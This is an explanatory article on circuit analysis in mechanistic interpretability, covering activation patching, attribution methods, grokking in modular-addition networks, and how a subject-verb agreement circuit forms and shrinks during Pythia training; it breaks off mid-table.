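# Circuit analysis of how neural networks form and store knowledge

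## What a circuit is and how one is tested

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining a neural network's behaviour by identifying the few internal parts that produce it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. It is needed because much of what a network does is determined automatically during training. Engineers choose an architecture and training data, and a procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part acts on another, until the outputs improve. A language model trained on enough text can complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" although nobody wrote that fact into it, so its weights must somehow hold the fact and its computation must retrieve it. Researchers use circuits to study this storage and retrieval, and to follow how they develop during training.

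Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Much of the difficulty is in the first and last steps, because the parts defined by the architecture make poor units of explanation and each of the usual tests can fail to rule out a wrong proposal.

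### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. The model turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers), which starts a running sum at that position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so layer 2 can pass information to layer 20 even if no layer in between uses it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits.

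Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from one position to another. Some of a head's weights determine which position it copies from, and others determine what it copies. In "The Colosseum is in", a head can copy information about the Colosseum to the word "in", where the model produces its answer. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes a result back to the stream.

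Elhage and Nanda's group mostly studied models without MLP layers, because they had made much less progress in understanding those layers. The omission was awkward for anyone interested in how models store knowledge, since much of the later search for stored facts has focused on MLP layers.

### Features, circuits and superposition

The circuits programme began with image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims. The first is that a network's basic units are features, properties of the input that correspond to directions in a layer's activity (weighted combinations of neurons, or sometimes single neurons). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different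 tasks.

Olah and colleagues' best example of a readable circuit is the curve detector. Certain neurons in InceptionV1 fire for a curve at a particular angle, and they take much of their input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. When Olah and colleagues plotted the weights between a simple detector and a later one of the same orientation, the positive weights lay along a curve. The later neuron in effect detects a matching piece of curve at each point along that curve. A claim of this kind is falsifiable, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

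Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. Their evidence for the third was anecdotal and consisted only of a couple of low-level visual features that recurred across several architectures.

Researchers studying language models adopted the word "circuit" but use it more loosely. The nodes are now usually whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of features, and an edge is the route by which one node's output reaches another node's input. Every node writes to the residual stream and every later node reads from it, so the number of edges grows quickly with the number of nodes. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads each, has 32,491 edges.

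Coarse units are convenient. Finer units, such as neurons, would be better if they were readable, but often they are not. Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to one concept, while others are polysemantic and respond to several. InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no property common to all three. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Two successive layers of InceptionV1 suggest how polysemantic neurons arise. The first contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next has no such neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

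In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this deliberately in tiny networks that had to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five features, and all the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning each was usually zero, the network represented more of them by using directions that were not all at right angles to each other.

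The drawback of this arrangement is that features interfere with each other. For example, five features, A to E, can be represented by directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, about 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only A. But if A and C are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.19, while B, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The same filter then removes A and C and leaves B, which was not in the input. The arrangement therefore works only where features seldom occur together. In language, that is probably most of the time. Few sentences, for example, concern both the Colosseum and subtraction.

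The researchers who ran the toy experiments thought it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. But polysemantic neurons are common in language models, and Sharkey and colleagues note that individual attention heads have the same problem. Some researchers respond by using a second network to extract feature directions from a trained model. Others train models from the start to have mostly zero weights.

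### Storage, retrieval and formation

A sentence such as "the model stores this fact in layer 8" can mean several things. It helps to separate three questions about knowledge because each needs different evidence.

To show that particular weights store a fact, a researcher has to change them and find that this fact changes while unrelated ones stay the same. Evidence about retrieval comes from interfering with activations, the temporary values that the network computes while it processes a prompt, in the middle of a run. To study formation, researchers can use a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to show when a mechanism appears. To show what caused it, they have to alter the training and compare the results.

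Evidence of where a model retrieves a fact is easily mistaken for evidence of where it stores the fact. Suppose a model is asked what language a person speaks, and copying the output of one late attention head from another run is enough to make it answer "German". That output evidently carried the information, but the weights that link the person to the language may be many layers earlier, and the head may only pass the result along. Probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, provide even weaker evidence, because they detect correlations and a model can contain information it never uses.

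In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) look for knowledge circuits at successive checkpoints while a model is still learning. They contrast this study of formation with earlier work on retrieval, which they say examined only facts that a finished model already held. But the tool they apply at each checkpoint is still a retrieval tool, which shows how the model produces an answer at that point in training. How the circuit changed between checkpoints has to be inferred from the sequence of results.

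### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means overwriting a part's activation to see what the model can no longer do. Overwriting it with zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task, because later parts may rely on the part's average output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zeros in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used averages instead. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To ablate an attention head, they replaced its output with its mean output over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. This mean preserves the information that there is a name in a given position but removes which name it is.

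An ablation still cannot separate the different kinds of information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The prompt is in English, concerns a particular landmark and calls for a location, and losing any of this information can spoil the answer. Activation patching isolates one of these features by replacing activations with those from a second prompt that differs only in that feature.

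For example, the clean prompt might be "The native language of Angela Merkel is" and the corrupted prompt "The native language of Bill Gates is". The measure would be the logit of "German" minus the logit of "English".

1. Run the model on the Merkel prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is +4.
2. Run the model on the Gates prompt. The logit difference is −3.
3. Run the Gates prompt again, but at one chosen node overwrite the activation with the saved value from the Merkel run. Let all later layers compute as usual from there.
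4. Read off the new logit difference. Say it is +0.5.
5. Repeat for every other node of interest.

The outputs of the two unpatched runs differ by 7 and the patch moved the output by 3.5, so patching this node recovers 3.5/7, or 50%, of the difference. In general, if $b$ is the clean value, $b'$ the corrupted value and $m$ the patched value, the recovered share is $(m-b')/(b-b')$.

The 50% is evidence only about the difference between the two prompts. Nodes that prepare for the answer to be a language of some kind behave alike in both runs, so patching them changes nothing and the test misses them, however essential they are. The shares of different nodes also don't have to add up to 100%, since a later node may only pass on what an earlier one supplied. A patch that damaged the model so that it no longer favoured either language would bring the logit difference to 0 and so "recover" 3/7,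 or 43%. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other measures, but for this reason they advise checking the two logits separately. A real effect should raise the logit for "German" as well as lower the one for "English".

The direction of the patch also determines what is tested. The example copies clean values into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether the patched part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted values into a clean run, called noising, tests whether the part is necessary, since the behaviour should fail without it if it is.

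A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a node fires only if both A and B supply the right signal. Corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted. If the node needs only one of the two signals, restoring A is sufficient, but A isn't necessary, because B still supplies the right signal when A alone is corrupted. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss A in one of these cases.

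Real models contain both arrangements. In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues identified "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When they knocked out all of these heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. A simple noising experiment would have made the name movers look almost irrelevant.

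Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, because a late node's activation from the clean run already reflects the effects of every clean node before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", but restoring only the head's output is not, even though the circuit needs the head.

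### Estimating the effect of every edge

Patching each edge requires another run of the model, and even GPT-2 small has more than thirty thousand edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of each patch using gradients, which training also uses. A gradient gives the change in a loss (a number that is lower when the model does better) for a very small change in some internal value. Multiplying the gradient by the actual difference in activation between the two prompts approximates the effect of patching. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

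The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. In a made-up network, a single internal value equals the input, which is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss falls by 1 for each unit as the value rises from 0 to 2, then stays constant. Patching the value from 4 to 0 raises the loss by 2, but the slope at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the value a score of zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repair this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two inputs, a technique known as integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

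$$S(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of node $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $z$ and $z'$ without a subscript are the vectors for the two prompts' input tokens. $L$ is the loss, the derivative is taken at the input of node $v$, and $m$ is now the number of blends, not a patched value. The score approximates how much the loss would change if the corrupted value replaced the clean one on that edge alone. In the made-up network, five blends fall at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0. The slope is −1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the difference of −4 gives 1.6, fairly close to the true change of 2.

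Hanna and colleagues also settled on five blends. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, their scores always had a correlation above 0.8 with the true patching effects, higher than plain EAP's. The circuits were at least as good as EAP's, and much better for subject–verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet *are*"), where EAP found no working circuit until it had 1,000 edges. But EAP-IG did not consistently have the smaller error in estimating individual effects. On the Mary and John task, measured by logit difference, its circuits levelled off at about 0.6 of the full model's performance, while circuits built from real patching soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG is a good way to find candidate circuits, but they still need testing.

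*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to nodes instead of edges. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares blending the inputs with blending the activations at each layer, which takes more computation. Both EAP and EAP-IG require a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. They are therefore better suited to knowledge with an obvious contrast, such as one person's native language against another's, than to knowledge without one.

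### Criteria for a good circuit

A researcher proposes a circuit by keeping some of the scored edges and discarding the rest. Wang and colleagues set out three criteria for judging it. In these criteria, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F$ of a set is the average performance on the task when everything outside that set is ablated. $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with the parts in $K$ removed.

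- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit contains everything that the model uses. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ affects circuit and model alike, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no idle parts. For every node $v$ in it there is some set $K$ of other nodes such that, with $K$ already gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference.

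The paper's toy example shows how a circuit can meet one criterion and fail another. In it, a model has two identical routes for solving a task, left and right, each sufficient on its own, and a node that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left route | yes | no | yes |
| Left and right routes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both routes and the idle node | yes | yes | no |

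A circuit containing only the left route reproduces the model's performance perfectly. Removing that route from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with nothing, but the model can still use the right route. Completeness guarantees faithfulness, since the removed subset $K$ can be empty, but this example shows that faithfulness doesn't guarantee completeness. Faithfulness also takes far less computation to measure. Checking completeness fully requires testing every subset of the circuit, which for 26 heads means about 67 million subsets, even without distinguishing the positions at which each head acts.

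Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary and John task, and it reached 87% of the model's performance. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model revealed no serious gap between the two. However, a search that picked heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible found subsets where the two differed by up to 3.09, compared with the model's full logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the model's performance, closer than the 26-head circuit's gap of 0.46, but simple knockouts showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would therefore have given a researcher no reason to prefer the 26-head circuit, even though it was the better explanation.

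Some attention heads work against the right answer. A circuit that omits them can match or exceed the full model's performance while leaving out part of what the model does. Hanna and colleagues therefore keep edges with large positive or negative scores, and they warn that a circuit with high faithfulness may still lack parts that work against the right answer.

Faithfulness in this sense concerns outputs. A stricter version also requires the circuit to reach them by the same computation as the model, which causal scrubbing tries to test. Several different circuits may pass the looser version for one behaviour. These results hold only for the kind of prompt used to obtain them. Wang and colleagues' circuit detects which name occurs twice, so they inserted a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then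 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had used the circuit to find a real weakness, but it did not fully explain the failure, because some of its heads now attended to the extra "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

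## Modular addition: a small network followed from memorising to computing

Wang and colleagues' circuit describes how a trained model handles one kind of sentence. Modular addition allows a fuller analysis because researchers can train a network on it from scratch, save checkpoints during training and test every question in the task.

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Each input has the form "a b =", where a and b run from 0 to 112, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The training set contained 30% of them, about 3,830, and the rest were used for testing. The main network had a single layer with four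 attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It received each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3.

By about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the network had memorised the training sums but still did badly on unseen ones. There was little visible change for thousands of epochs, until accuracy on unseen sums rose quickly to nearly 100% around epoch 10,000. This delayed jump is known as grokking, and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. One suggested explanation was that training moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises. To find out whether anything was building up before the jump, Nanda and colleagues first had to work out what the finished network does.

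### The algorithm

The network's embedding matrix, which turns each input token into a vector, places the numbers around a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus, and the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle. With $k=1$, the numbers go round the circle once, in order. With $k=2$, each step is twice as long, so they go round twice.

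Adding two numbers now amounts to adding their angles, and the wrap-around needs no extra work because a full turn leads back to the same point. But the network has only the cosines and sines, so it has to multiply them. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two input angles, the school identities are:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

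A third identity then compares the result with each candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma = w_k c$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos\gamma\cos(\alpha+\beta) + \sin\gamma\sin(\alpha+\beta)$$

For each candidate $c$, $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are fixed numbers that the output weights can hold, so this step is just a weighted sum. The logit of $c$ is a sum of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ over the frequencies in use, with a weight for each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

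Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, whose answer is 1. With $k=1$, each step is 51.4 degrees. The number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
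|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but it leads the runners-up, at 0.62, by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency widens the lead to 1.60. With 113 numbers, a single frequency gives a much smaller lead. At $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

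### Checking it against the network

Nanda and colleagues found these waves at every stage of the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had activations that mostly followed a single frequency. The weights from neurons to logits could be approximated using ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, across all sums and all candidate answers.

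They traced part of the multiplication to attention. For each position, a head multiplies what it copies by how strongly it attends there. In this network both quantities vary as waves in the inputs, so their product contains the terms used in the identities. Two of the four heads worked this way, and the other two mainly made the embeddings larger.

Patterns like these could still be by-products, so Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing (4.73). When they removed every frequency except the key five from the logits, the loss fell by 70%. The circuit alone did better than the whole network, and the rest of the network could not do the task without it. This result is cleaner than the one for Mary and John, where backup heads took over from the parts that Wang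 and colleagues knocked out.

### The circuit during training

Once the algorithm is known, the same ablations can track how it develops during training. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly while the network's visible behaviour stays the same. **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it measures how well the circuit would do by itself. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed. There is no reason for memorised answers to favour particular frequencies, so removing five should raise the loss only slightly in a network that relies on memorisation.

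| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the phase shown in the middle row, the network still gets the training sums right, but the rising excluded loss shows that it is increasingly calculating the answers instead of recalling them. The calculation also helps on unseen sums, but the remaining memorisation adds noise that hides the improvement. This is why test accuracy jumps only later, when training removes what is left of the memorisation.

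Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking. The curves support a slightly weaker claim, because restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, which means the circuit was still improving then. But the circuit had clearly begun growing thousands of epochs before test accuracy changed, and random wandering would not explain that early growth.

The most likely cause of the change is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours solutions with small weights. The sum of the squared weights fell during the middle phase, but runs with altered training give stronger evidence. Without weight decay, the network never grokked and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size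 of the weights did not.

The amount of training data also mattered. When trained on 30 to 50% of the sums, the network grokked. With 60% or more it generalised immediately, and with 10 or 20% it had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising becomes more complex with each extra sum, while the calculation does not. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory of competing circuits and used it to predict new behaviour. One prediction, which they confirmed, was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples.

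### Limits of the progress measures

Both measures depend on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues identified in the finished network. They mention a version that doesn't need those frequencies. It removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and takes the largest resulting loss, and it gave broadly similar curves. Someone could compute it during training, but only if they had already learned from a finished network that frequencies matter. Neither version predicts when the jump will come.

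*Where Grokking Happens* (2026) points out another gap in the measures. They act on the logits, so they track the algorithm's progress but don't show which component changed its role. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, offer a partial answer for a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention, trained to add modulo 31. At intervals during training, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations using only the training sums, and tested it on unseen sums without ever installing it in the network. In all 20 runs, the new layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The training loss varied by less than 8% over the period they studied.

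The hidden layer thus contained the information needed to add unseen numbers while the output layer still did not use it. This is an example of the problem with probes. The delay may differ in length in ordinary training, because Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an update rule that takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is.

### Clock and pizza

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Fourier algorithm in every network that generalised under weight decay, but they had not altered the attention mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the "clock" and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that it could not multiply the inputs together. Both networks learned to add modulo 59 and placed the numbers on circles.

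The second network seemed to use another method, which Zhong and colleagues called the "pizza". It averages the two points on the circle and works from the midpoint, which lies inside the circle. The direction of the midpoint gives half the summed angle, or exactly the opposite direction, and absolute values remove the ambiguity. ReLU neurons, which set negative inputs to zero, can easily compute those. The resulting score is

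$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first makes the network's confidence depend on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1, and with $k=1$ the clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. When two points are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint falls on the centre and has no direction, so the network needs several circles to compensate for one another. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle and 91.4% when they left it with three.

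Their tests clearly distinguished the two networks. When they kept only one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two types. Networks with more attention tended to use the clock, and wider networks needed more attention to do so. Most of their networks fitted neither description, though. By their strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers.

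The contrast has since become less certain. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had trained. They sorted the neurons by frequency and analysed the inputs to each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a filled disc, the shape expected of a pizza network. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which had been expected only of pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

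On their account, a first-layer neuron receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, and the products appear only after the ReLU is applied to that sum. This is enough to do the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of such neurons, with no attention and with randomly shifted waves, gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types more abstractly, as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which several remainders together identify a number that none could identify alone. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, frequency 14 barely distinguished answers that differed by 8, and other frequencies were needed to separate them.

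The two networks still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measures, but whether they run two algorithms or two variants of one depends partly on how detailed the description should be. Researchers agree on the circular embeddings and the cosine in the logits. They disagree about the step between them, where Nanda and colleagues had assigned part of the multiplication to attention.

### Which parts recur

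Olah and colleagues had proposed, with little evidence, that similar circuits form in different networks. Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks, based on mathematical groups, on which researchers could test this properly. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects form a group in which the order of combination matters.

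In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used the same general method. The network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the two input matrices and gives the highest score to the candidate whose inverse exactly undoes the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method reduces to the Fourier algorithm. Their progress measures showed the same three phases for permutations as for modular addition.

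But the networks learned different matrices. Each group has several basic families of matrices, much as modular addition has several frequencies. Fifty networks trained on permutations of five objects, which differed only in their random starting weights and choices, learned different families and different numbers of them. Nanda and colleagues' addition networks had also varied, with another run settling on the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share a method, and against "strong" universality, in which they would share the particular circuits.

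Even the common method is open to question. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of networks trained on permutations that found circuits based on cosets. Cosets are blocks of related elements, such as all the permutations that send the first object to third place. More than one circuit explanation can fit the same behaviour, and this problem also arises outside arithmetic.

Later work traces some of the variation to the training procedure. Chughtai and colleagues had wondered whether what a network would learn could be predicted from its starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that in two-layer networks, the starting weights determine which frequencies the network learns. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule produced circuits that ranged from concentrated to almost fully distributed, though all performed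 the same periodic computation. Earlier studies had trained their networks with similar rules, so the small circuits they found may result as much from those rules as from the task.

### Why so complete an analysis was possible

Nanda and colleagues could recognise the trigonometric identities because they knew what the network had to compute. Modular multiplication shows how much such knowledge matters. An earlier study reported that networks trained on it used "all frequencies", with no clear pattern. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* uses this to extend the clock to multiplication. If a network arranges numbers by exponent, its circuit is simple but looks formless to anyone who analyses the numbers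 in their usual order.

The network was also small enough for people to examine every head and sort all 512 neurons, though this took a great deal of manual work. They could list all 12,769 possible sums, which the Fourier analysis of the logits requires. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) points out that a finite table also lets researchers check every held-out answer exactly.

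Language models offer none of this in full. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that researchers have found similar Fourier features in large models doing arithmetic, and researchers have also followed other circuits as they form and reorganise during language-model training. But nobody can list every sentence that a language model might be given. Much of what it learns also differs from addition because no rule generates it. The network of Nanda and colleagues could discard its memorised sums because it could compute them all from a rule, but a language model has to keep storing the location of the Colosseum to answer correctly.

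## Grammar and copying: circuits followed through language-model training

English subject–verb agreement follows a rule, as modular addition does, but a language model has to learn the rule from ordinary text along with everything else. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". The model has to detect that the subject is plural, carry that information to the position where it predicts the verb, and favour the plural form there. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the parts that do this at successive checkpoints of eleven language models.

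The models belong to Pythia, an open suite whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, up to step 143,000 (about 300 billion tokens). One is pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. The other ten are versions of the smaller pythia-410m, each trained from a different random seed.

### Measuring agreement and finding the neurons

The test sentences come in minimal pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model gets a pair right only if it gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in both sentences. This matters because early in training the models favored singular verbs whatever the subject, which would have earned them 50% if each sentence were scored separately. With pair scoring, no model had reached 2%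 by step 512.

Yao and colleagues also measured how strongly a model prefers one verb over the other. Call one sentence of the pair the base, $b$, and the other the source, $s$. The agreement gap, $G$, is the average log ratio of the probability of the base sentence's verb to the probability of the source sentence's verb. For a singular base, the log ratio is $\log(p(\text{is})/p(\text{are}))$. A competent model has a positive gap on the base sentence and a negative one on the source. The finished pythia-1b has gaps of +3.48 and −3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

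For any proposed set of parts $C$, they then calculated two scores:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^{b}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C)=\frac{G^{b}-G^{C\leftarrow s}}{G^{b}-G^{s}}$$

Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when average activations replace those of $C$. Sufficiency is the recovered share used in activation patching, which measures how far the gap shifts towards the other verb when $C$ receives its activations from the other sentence. For Yao and colleagues' final circuit, averaging reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Patching moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, a shift of 5.77 out of a possible 6.96, which gives a sufficiency of 83%.

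Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they first ranked the neurons with relevance patching (RelP). Its score for neuron $n$ is

$$\mathrm{RelP}(n)=\mathbb{E}\left[v_n\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}\right]$$

where $v_n$ is the neuron's activation on the base sentence, $m$ is the agreement gap for that sentence, and the average runs over the training pairs. Like edge attribution patching, RelP relies on a gradient, but it takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model whose nonlinear steps are frozen. If a neuron turned an input of 2 into an output of 1.95, for instance, the copy treats it as multiplying by 0.98. Freezing makes the gradient less noisy. A high positive score suggests that the neuron supports the right verb, and Yao and colleagues checked the suggestion by intervening on the neurons.

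To follow the circuit's size, they took the neurons at the subject's position in rank order and asked how many they needed:

$$k_{50}=\min\{k:\min(\mathrm{Nec}(C_k),\,\mathrm{Suff}(C_k))\ge 50\%\}$$

The set $C_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked neurons, so $k_{50}$ is the size of the smallest such set that is at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient. They tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so a value such as 21 is an estimate.

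### The circuit shrinks and moves

By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and pythia-1b had reached 99.0%. By the end, these figures had fallen slightly, to 91.7% and 94.8%. The final mistakes of pythia-1b all involved a nearby noun of the opposite number. Its agreement gap, meanwhile, had grown slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48. From these numbers alone, one would conclude that the model learned agreement early and that how it handled agreement changed little afterward.

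The parts responsible for agreement changed a great deal over the same period. The table shows these changes in pythia-1b. L15 H7 means head 7 of layer 15, counting from zero, and each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Step | $k_{50}$ | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
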